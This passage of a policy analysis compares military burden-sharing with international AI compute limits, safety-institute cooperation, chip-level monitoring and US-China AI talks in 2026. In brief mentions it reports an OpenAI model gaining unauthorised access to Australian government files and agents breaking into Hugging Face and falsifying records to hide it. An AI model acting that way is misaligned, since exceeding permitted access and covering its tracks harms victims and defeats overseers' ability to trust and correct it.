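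The UAE faces a licence requirement too, with an exception for pre-approved companies. Many Israeli chip designers are also affected. Under the rule, a factory anywhere needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the bureau has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized", a status closed to companies based in Israel. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for designers without approval. Israel, Singapore and the UAE had all just promised to protect sensitive technologies together with the United States, but none of them got an exemption for making that promise.

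Washington has sometimes retreated after partners objected. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for access to American chips. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repeals most of it. The new administration wanted its own policy anyway, so the episode may not be a good guide to the protesters' influence.

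In June 2026 the United States restricted AI models as well as chips. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from its newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

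The National reports that, according to Anthropic, the department spoke of a risk that someone could compromise the models and that they could fall into the wrong hands. This is closer to a safety concern than anything in the 2022 chip rules, though it is about who uses the models, not what they might do by themselves. The order made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica states. That same month, at the group's summit in Washington, Helberg told member states that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". A State Department representative saw no contradiction, and said the coalition rested on the understanding that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies go together.

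Partner governments such as Britain and Japan could not refuse to take part the way Turkey did in 2003, because the order went to an American company. The question of whether states follow hardly arises for such a measure. The measure can still affect whether they follow next time, since a government that has seen a leading state switch off a service without warning has reason to wonder what else that state might switch off.

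European leaders have drawn that conclusion, at least in public. At a conference in Paris in early December, Ursula von der Leyen said the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). She did not single out the June order. Eight companies, including ASML and Mistral, promised joint projects on computing capacity and chip design, and 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion. By comparison, five American companies expected to spend over $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

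Japan is trying something similar with Noetra, a venture backed by 44 companies and other organisations that is developing Japanese AI models for robots and factories. Brookings notes that Noetra's computing cluster will use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so the US government would still have some control over the hardware.

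## How contributions of compute and data differ from contributions of troops

Most research on how allies divide a burden concerns troops and defence budgets, and only part of it applies to AI. Nearly all governments have soldiers, but few have a company like ASML or Nvidia whose sales they could restrict.

A state can contribute compute by supplying chips, data centres or electricity for others to use, or by limiting what companies on its territory do with their own compute. Limits matter more than supplies for safety agreements, and a state that fails to impose them can cause much more harm than one that fails to send a battalion.

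### How allies share military burdens

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives the classic account of why allies contribute unequally. It treats deterrence as a public good: once one ally pays for it, the others benefit too. Suppose a large state would buy 100 units of defence on its own and a small neighbour would buy 30. When they ally, each benefits from what the other buys, so the large state buys only enough to bring their total to 100. The small state wanted only 30 and gets more than that for free, so it buys nothing.

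In a more realistic version, the small state spends part of what it saves on extra defence, so it pays something, but less than its share of the benefit. The alliance also buys too little defence, because each ally ignores what its spending is worth to the others.

In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national income on defence, and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across 14 NATO members, Olson and Zeckhauser found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Larger economies therefore tended to spend a larger share, but not consistently. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 and spent 7.7%, more than Britain. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so its army served a national purpose as well as the alliance.

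If the theory carries over to AI, the United States would pay for a disproportionate share of safety work and smaller states would contribute less than they gain. The United States could do little about this, since a large ally can hardly threaten to stop contributing when it values the result most. Olson and Zeckhauser allow one exception, for wars and similar emergencies, when a state may want all the security it can get and not cut back as its allies do more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew. Governments might do the same with AI if they feared it as much as the shared-danger view requires.

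Allies can also pay instead of fighting. Japan and Germany sent no soldiers to the 1991 Gulf War, and an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1991) attributed their first donations to "massive U.S. arm-twisting". Foreign governments eventually pledged about $54 billion to the United States and had paid 94% of it by November 1991, according to GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors. Saudi Arabia pledged $16.8 billion, Kuwait $16.0 billion, Japan $10.7 billion and Germany $6.6 billion, according to budget office figures in the Los Angeles Times' *PAYING THE COSTS*.

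Kuwait and Saudi Arabia were paying for their own defence, but Japan's contribution is harder to explain. Bennett, Lepgold and Unger (1994), in *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War*, compared possible reasons for contributing, including a state's size, the threat it faced and its dependence on allies. Japan's dependence on the United States would have led them to expect its contribution, but its size and the threat it faced would not. They warn that the evidence for dependence could be stronger, because Japan was one of the countries where that explanation was most likely to hold.

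Japan could contribute money instead of soldiers because the United States had soldiers of its own to send. With a limit on compute, a government whose own companies exceed the limit has broken it, even if that government pays others to comply.

Even a count of soldiers can overstate what an ally gives. In February 2011, when the coalition in Afghanistan was at its largest, the United States had roughly 100,000 troops there and its allies together had 41,893 (Davidson 2021). But many governments restricted what their soldiers could do. *Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald) reports between 50 and 80 known restrictions, which NATO calls caveats. A caveat might keep troops inside one region or forbid them to fire first.

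In 2006 a crowd attacked a Norwegian base in the northern Afghan town of Meymana. Other NATO troops were nearby, but their governments, most importantly Germany's, did not allow them to leave their own areas. British soldiers eventually came to help. *NATO at War* (2014), the first chapter of Auerswald and Saideman's book on the coalition, also reports that by the end of 2009 Canada had lost 138 soldiers with a contingent of 2,830, while Germany had lost 29 with a contingent of 4,245.

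For the article on caveats, Saideman and Auerswald interviewed about 85 officials and officers and compared Canada, France and Germany. They attribute caveats mainly to the form of government, because when several parties have to agree to send troops, the reluctant ones demand conditions. Public opinion, the level of threat and military culture explained less. Their book, *NATO in Afghanistan*, draws on more than 250 interviews and also finds that coalition governments such as Germany's and the Netherlands' differ from those led by a president or a single party.

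This evidence comes from one war, but the mechanism is not specific to soldiers. A Dutch or German coalition government might attach conditions to an AI commitment for the same reason, and a list of signatories would not show them.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The effect of one state's failure to contribute depends on how the contributions combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished cases where a group gets the sum of what its members provide, only the smallest contribution (the weakest link), or only the largest (the best shot). Suppose ten states each provide 10 units. If one provides nothing instead, the sum falls from 100 to 90, the smallest contribution falls from 10 to 0, and the largest stays at 10.

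Troop contributions are mostly additive. If a state that supplies 10% of a force withdraws, the other 90% remains, and the commander can spread those troops more thinly or ask another government to fill the gap. Meymana is a partial exception, because a base that nobody is allowed to reinforce has only its own garrison to defend it.

A limit on compute is closer to a weakest link, because one country outside the agreement could eventually exceed it. Suppose the members cap the compute used to train any model, and an outside country has a tenth of that amount. If its stock doubles every six months, it reaches the cap after about 20 months. In general, the time it needs is the doubling time multiplied by log<sub>2</sub>(1/s), where s is its starting share of the cap.

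| Outsider's starting share of the cap | Months to reach the cap, doubling every 6 months | Months to reach the cap, doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 80 |
| 10% | 20 | 40 |
| 25% | 12 | 24 |
| 50% | 6 | 12 |

These growth rates are hypothetical, and better algorithms would shorten the times. If better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after about 13 months the outsider that began at 10% could train a model as capable as the cap originally allowed.

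A commander notices a missing brigade at once, but the agreement on compute would seem to be working for most of the 20 months, because the outsider would still be below the cap.

The table also helps explain what different states can contribute. An outsider that starts at 10% and doubles every year needs as long as one that starts at 1% and doubles every six months. States at a chokepoint can slow an outsider's growth by refusing to sell it chips or the machines that make them. A state with land and cheap electricity, such as Norway or the United Arab Emirates, can refuse to host the outsider's data centres. This contributes less, because the outsider needs only one other willing host.

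The weakest-link comparison is inexact because the members have still gained 20 months, and each developer that stops may remove some risk of its own. In Gan's two-country example, one country's restraint halves the assumed risk of catastrophe, whereas in a pure weakest-link case it would change nothing. How well the comparison fits depends largely on whether the main danger is a single system that passes some level of capability or many developers who each take chances.

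Barrett's models add up each country's restraint, which suits greenhouse gas emissions. The weakest-link case, where the result depends on the smallest contribution, is in one way more hopeful because nobody can rely on others to make up for a low contribution. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding in this case and the most when the result depends on the largest contribution, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. But the experiments, like Barrett's models, leave out the lead that a country gains by training past a limit, so they probably make compute limits look easier than they are.

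*One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports experiments in which groups had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. This uncertainty was particularly harmful in weakest-link groups. States face a similar uncertainty because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI system would need.

Safety testing is closer to a best-shot public good. If one institute works out how to measure whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, every government can use the method, and nine cruder versions add little, so the main difficulty is free riding. By October 2026 nearly 30 countries supported an international statement calling for independent evaluations, according to a Finnish ministry count reported in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The statement is presumably the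 September call, which began with 20 states. Far fewer governments have an institute that can run such evaluations on the most advanced models.

The best-shot comparison applies to knowing how to test, but making sure developers test is a weakest-link problem, because one untested model could cause the harm.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The main example of governments pooling their work on AI safety is the network that grew out of the Seoul Statement of 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but did not become members, and Kenya filled the last place.

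The statement suggests that members share resources and develop tests together, but does not require it. CSIS thought the United States would benefit from leading the network, since the practices its members agreed on would mostly affect American companies. Smaller members are attracted by access to research they could not afford alone.

Membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes requires little of states beyond staff time. CSIS notes that this time comes from a small group of officials who also have to deal with the G7, the OECD, the UN and various standards bodies. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, governments and foundations announced a little over $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Allies pledged nearly 5,000 times that amount to the United States for the Gulf War.

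In the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents. Joint tests of open models need no company's permission, but they leave out the strongest models, which companies do not release for download.

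In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British institute had done when it became the AI Security Institute. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 but stayed in the network, which is easy to remain in because it is a technical group that requires little of its members.

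*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first joint guide for outside evaluators. The guide covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable and draw out everything a model can do. Members divided some other questions among themselves. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of the models inside them, Canada's about what evaluators should publish, and France's about what to test first when staff and computing time are short. Smaller institutes can therefore contribute something useful even if they cannot match the best one.

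Britain's institute is the world's best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But Britain has no major AI developer, and the institute depends on voluntary agreements with mostly American companies. In September 2026 it emerged that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

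The US soon reversed its position. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American companies could again give Britain early access to their models. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him warning that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

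Safety testing depends on the best contributor, which in this case was the British institute. Its staff and methods stayed the same throughout, but it does not control what it tests, and another government could stop it from working on some of the models that mattered most. Soldiers also depend on their allies, for transport or air support, but a government that has sent a battalion usually keeps control of it.

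### Test data and incident reports

Sharing test data can destroy its value. In its contribution to the network's work, Canada's institute argued for openness about a test's purpose and methods, except for sensitive details such as questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Attackers could use these details, and a good score would mean little if the details had ended up in the model's training data.

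A recent American test has the same problem. The company Scale AI and the American member institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, wrote 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the company kept the questions private. Such a test loses value as more people see it, so institutes have good reason to share methods and results more freely than questions.

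Incident reports become more useful as more governments share them, since each report can warn of a failure that nobody else has seen. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) adds that they wanted the registry to become public eventually. According to ABC Color, the signatories of the Paris Call promised only to consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and to build their common framework for evaluating models on the network's work.

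Any government can report an attack on its own systems, whether or not it has an AI industry. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. But a victim sees only the effects. The developer usually has the records of what the model was doing, and it may not want competitors, customers or courts to see them.

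### What contributions cost the giver

| | Troops | Limits on compute | Test data and incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can contribute | Almost any state | States with data centres, developers or a chokepoint | States with skilled testers, access to models or incidents to report |
| Who bears the cost | Soldiers and their families, then taxpayers | Companies and their customers | Public institutes and the companies they test |
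| Can others check it? | Numbers are easy to check, caveats harder | Buildings are visible, but what the chips do is not | Partly, by repeating the test |
| Can the giver withdraw it? | Yes, over weeks or months | Yes, almost at once | No, once others have copies |
| Does it weaken the giver against rivals? | While the troops are away | Yes, if rivals keep training | Yes, if it reveals secrets or weaknesses |

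Small states can contribute a few troops, as Iceland and Luxembourg did with eight people each in the international force in Afghanistan at the end of 2009. But few small states have any frontier AI training to limit, so they can contribute more by testing AI systems, hosting data centres or reporting incidents.

Troop contributions and limits on AI training also carry different political risks. The Dutch government fell in 2010 over whether to keep troops in Afghanistan. A limit on training deprives people only of models they have never used, so a government may find it easier to agree to one than to send troops, but harder to refuse the exceptions that companies ask for.

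The most dangerous difference is probably in how states withdraw. A government that leaves a military coalition has to bring its soldiers home, which its allies can see. A company that has paused training still has its chips and staff, and could start again within days of its government's decision. Shared data, by contrast, cannot be taken back, so governments will hesitate to hand it over, but those that receive it don't have to worry about the giver changing its mind.

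Countries did not fall behind one another by sending troops to Afghanistan, but a country that holds back on AI helps any rival that cheats. Verifying contributions therefore matters far more for compute than for troops. NATO's own troop counts were inexact, according to *NATO at War*, but the coalition still functioned. A similar error in counting compute could hide a forbidden training run.

### How hardware could make compute limits visible

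Customs records and electricity use give a rough idea of how many chips a country has, but not of how they are used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the chips themselves should provide evidence of their use. The proposal, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, is a design for devices that do not yet exist.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that can read all the data and instructions passing in and out. The second processor would use a secret key to sign statements about what the chip had done. Devices could combine their statements, so a country could prove that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of compute without revealing the exact amount or how it trained the model. If anyone tampered with the case, the device would erase the key, and it could also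 permanently disable the chip. A device could also show roughly where it was by proving that it was close to a trusted landmark.

Governments could also use the devices to enforce a limit. A device might block large training jobs that lack a valid licence, or disable the chip unless the owner installed an update every three months. A group of states could share the power to change the rules, so that no single government could switch off another's chips.

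Devices that did much of the inspectors' work might make joining more attractive as well as cheating harder. In Gan's model, a pause lasts longer when monitoring is cheaper, and these devices might have a similar effect, although somebody would have to pay to make and guard them. They would also reduce the risk that inspectors learn military secrets.

Rivals would first have to trust the devices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes existing commercial designs as unlikely to be secure enough, and mentions the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Governments could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Or each device could contain two processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differ. The second processor would add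 to the price, but Aarne and Petrie think an increase in the extra cost from 5% to 10%, for example, would be bearable.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheat slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. The chance is more than 99% for 5,000 devices but less than 10% for 100. Sampling would therefore work much better against a state that needed thousands of chips for a secret training run than against a thief who wanted to copy a finished model, which might take only one compromised device.

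Chips already in use would not have the devices, so Aarne and Petrie want an international registry of those chips. If the world's stock of chips kept doubling every six months and all new chips carried the devices, the old ones would make up a quarter of the stock after one year and a sixteenth after two. But the old chips could still do as much computing as before until they wore out, so they could be used to exceed any cap low enough for them to reach.

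Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered compute would escape the system, but expect it to cover the most powerful models. Its coverage depends on which factories inspectors can enter. Inspectors in Taiwan could oversee much of the world's supply, but China could make its own chips without the devices.

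## Whether an agreement needs the United States and China first

Any agreement that limits frontier training needs both the United States and China eventually. Inspectors could not enter Chinese chip factories without China's consent, and a limit on compute that left out the United States would miss most of the world's AI chips. Supporters of such an agreement disagree about whether the two powers have to start it or whether middle powers could begin without them. Others oppose limits altogether and think no leading state should accept them while competing for the lead.

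### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The most detailed plan for starting with the two powers is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement to halt progress toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two powers could therefore gain much more time by pausing together than either could alone, but far less than the decades the institute thinks a halt might need.

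Under the draft, an Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council would set policy, approve inspections of suspicious sites, appoint the head of a technical body and amend the text, but only when both countries agreed. Either could also veto the technical body's decisions, and together they could admit other states to the Council. Other member states could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. In return for their control, the Council's members would pay the regular budget. Scher and colleagues modelled the Council on the IAEA board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members, so middle powers would have much less say over AI than they have over nuclear safeguards.

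Members would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so companies have already carried out runs that the ban would forbid.

Governments would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared sites open to inspectors. At half their top speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a smaller, unmonitored cluster would therefore struggle to break the ban.

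Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, only members could own large clusters, and they could usually buy chips from each other easily. Outsiders would get neither chips nor the machines to make them. Scher and colleagues expect these terms and the influence of the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. The draft would use sanctions against the rest. It thus combines a club with pressure from two leaders instead of one.

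The proposal also goes much further than a club. If any state seemed about to develop superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as one precedent. Because these measures would apply to members and outsiders alike, a government could not avoid them by refusing to sign. This weakens the usual reason to stay out of an agreement, but it would also make many governments wary of letting two countries write the rules.

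Taiwan poses a special problem because the agreement would need to cover its chip factories, but China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear energy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

In a hypothetical sequence described by Scher and colleagues, the leaders of the United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on services such as power grids. Officials would then set up secure channels and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems. The two countries would limit training only after both had tested ways of checking those limits.

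### Whether outsiders could undo it

One objection is that countries outside the agreement would carry on with the work it bans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepts that a single careless project anywhere could cancel out everyone else's restraint. It also describes three other problems. Members would have to pay for monitoring outsiders, which could deter small states while there were few members to share the cost. Researchers could move to countries without a ban. Companies there could undercut companies in member states, which would then lobby their governments against joining.

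MIRI argues that outsiders could do little without chips, since members would control the chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would shrink. Members could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help. Members would also ban outsiders' AI services from their markets. This ban would be easier to enforce than one on goods that AI helped to make, because a subscription to a foreign AI service is easy to recognise.

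MIRI's conclusion that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker" holds only if certain countries join. MIRI considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, and its argument about the supply chain assumes that the United States, China and their close allies are all members. Such an agreement might work without Indonesia or Brazil, but it could not work without China, which is building its own chip industry.

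Better algorithms would also help outsiders. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued, a country with 1% of the compute it needed would have enough after about 4.2 years (log<sub>3</sub>(100)) without acquiring more chips. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, but that ban would be harder to enforce because a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to find than a data centre.

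### Middle powers going first

A rival draft from December 2025 is for middle powers that do not want to wait for the United States and China. It argues that a middle power can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one by itself, which leaves it to ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. The draft recommends that middle powers instead form a coalition and pressure everyone, including the superpowers, to accept limits and inspections like those in MIRI's draft.

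Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally cut the country off from their economies. In extreme cases they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. Members would agree on these steps in advance, so a target would know the consequences of each breach, and they would act together, which would make it difficult for the target to retaliate against just one of them.

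The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Like the Council of Europe's five-ratification rule, this would keep the first signatories from acting almost alone. The population requirement is probably harder to meet. It would take about 1.6 billion people, and the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have fewer than 800 million. The coalition would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. India did not sign even the non-binding call for mandatory testing in September 2026.

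The designers expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, because outsiders would lose more trade. The ozone treaty's trade rules worked this way. Eventually each superpower might see that it could isolate the other by joining, and both might then prefer an agreement to a race.

One of two serious objections from readers of the proposal was that leaders who believed superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous economic losses to get it first. One of the designers agreed that the objection was reasonable and said it was why the draft included a right to self-defence. Sanctions might also slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to consider military deterrence.

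The other objection is that the United States could get members to leave one at a time. The coalition would share the harm from retaliation, but Washington could offer each government incentives or threaten it until leaving became worthwhile. The designer conceded that the first version did not address this. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but ultimately the governments would have to believe strongly in the danger. A government would be hard to persuade to leave if it thought the best it could expect from superintelligence was an American takeover.

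Recent events make the second objection look strong. The United States already treats partners differently depending on what they offer, as it did when it granted exemptions from its 2024 rules on chipmaking equipment. Belief in the danger also seems too weak so far, since fewer than half of the other Bletchley signatories signed the September 2026 call, which neither the United States nor China joined. A government that hesitates to sign a declaration without the United States is unlikely to impose an embargo on the United States.

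The threshold based on output and population may also be the wrong test. A coalition would have more influence over American companies if it included the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. But these governments would risk the most. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their security, and the Netherlands would give up ASML sales.

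### Bargaining for access or building models together

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, recommends that middle powers instead use this leverage to demand access to the best models on the same commercial terms as American companies. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China. It says the allies should give that help in return for the access.

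To make this harder to refuse, Forethought suggests that the allies host data centres for American developers, buy shares in those companies and come to depend on their products, so that cutting the allies off would cost the companies a lot of money. If Washington still denied them access, the allies could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres, to use if the United States broke the deal.

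Forethought also proposes that middle powers call for a pause if the United States seems headed for world domination, but it thinks Washington might refuse. The middle powers could then ask for a superintelligence built to refuse to attack other countries. Forethought admits that this would bind the United States permanently only if Americans handed military and political power to an AI system, which they might consider insane.

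The first part of this plan is much more practical than the second and more realistic than an embargo, but it would probably do little for safety. A government that has promised a steady supply of chips in return for access cannot easily threaten to cut it off over unsafe training. The threat to turn to China would also help the country in second place in the AI race. The United States can also withdraw access after granting it, as foreign users of Anthropic's newest models found in June 2026.

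Middle powers could instead build their own models together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) announced a proposal from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers at European institutes for "mid-sized economies" to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent. The researchers warned that countries without advanced models or the hardware to train them would have to choose "between dependence and weakness".

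A shared laboratory would give members a benefit they could withhold from outsiders, which a club needs. It would also give them staff who understood frontier systems well enough to inspect those built by others. But the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, and American companies own some of the rest. Forethought therefore advises against trying to compete. A laboratory that did catch up would add another competitor to the race unless its members had also agreed on limits.

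### The case against limits

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that the United States should not accept binding limits, whoever proposes them. In their view, countries that control AI will gain wealth and power, the United States is ahead, and a world in which China shaped the technology would be dangerous for democracies. They add that countries that cannot match American companies have an interest in treaties that hold those companies back.

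They also doubt that a treaty could work. People within one country disagree about what a "safe" or "aligned" system is, so governments with different political values are even less likely to agree. An international rule on what AI may say could conflict with the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Nuclear inspectors look for scarce, bulky materials, whereas AI inspectors would need to see models, data and code that companies and governments regard as secrets. Training an advanced model is very expensive now, but the cost is falling.

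McBride and Thierer's main argument is that states cheat on agreements when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that authoritarian states will do so most. They argue that if the United States held back, its rivals would catch up with it or overtake it. They consider dialogue on AI safety wise, but think it "would be foolish for the United States to tie its own hands".

Some of the January 2025 paper's arguments are now dated. It said AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats and gave little weight to systems that act by themselves, but OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face. It cited China's refusal to sign the 2024 text on military AI as a sign that such governments would not cooperate, but in 2026 the United States refused to sign the next one. It also mentioned companies' refusal to give safety institutes early access to models, but Britain's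 institute now tests the latest American models.

The point about secrets is harder to answer. Under MIRI's draft, a developer that wanted to train a model with more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. McBride and Thierer think no country would allow this. An outright ban on large runs would require less disclosure, because inspectors would only have to confirm that a cluster had not carried one out. Sealed devices on the chips might eventually do that without revealing anything else.

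The history of arms control gives some support to both sides of the argument about cheating. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, and kept a secret weapons programme that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, later admitted. The START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, allowed inspections, and the two countries carried out hundreds in its first few years. Their governments distrusted each other and reached the treaty only after nine years of intermittent talks, so rivalry did not rule out limits. But each country had enough warheads to destroy the other, and neither was giving up a lead, as a leader in AI would be.

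### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have started to discuss AI but have not limited it. When President Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that they reached no formal agreement on AI. President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was ahead by at least a year and perhaps two.

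Finke cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The president's beliefs about this gap may matter more to a decision about a pause than its actual size. Similarly, in Gan's model of a pause between two powers, an agreement becomes harder to reach when the leading power expects to win more of the race.

The United States and China still have to decide what the incident channel is for. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested that one side might notify the other when an AI agent broke into websites in either country, or when an accidental cyberattack shut down a hospital. Nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and falsified records to try to hide what they had done. A government can only report such an event if its companies have told it, so both countries would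 first need domestic reporting rules for their AI companies. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres.

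Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (interview in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends a 2024 agreement between the two countries to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. The new agreement is loose. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or who would check. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a more general aim, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026),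 with Xi telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

Trump sounded more open to rules after the meeting than he had in September. He said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". But he also said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). His administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

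These steps resemble the first two stages of the path that Scher and colleagues describe, a joint declaration followed by a channel between officials. The third stage, in which the two powers would limit training, is the first that would require either of them to give up much. Nothing they have agreed so far prevents a company from training a larger model. A training limit would be almost entirely about competition, whereas Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why the two leaders could reach it.

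Other countries also have nothing to follow yet. The incident channel is between two governments, and a middle power cannot join it. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How hard it should be to leave

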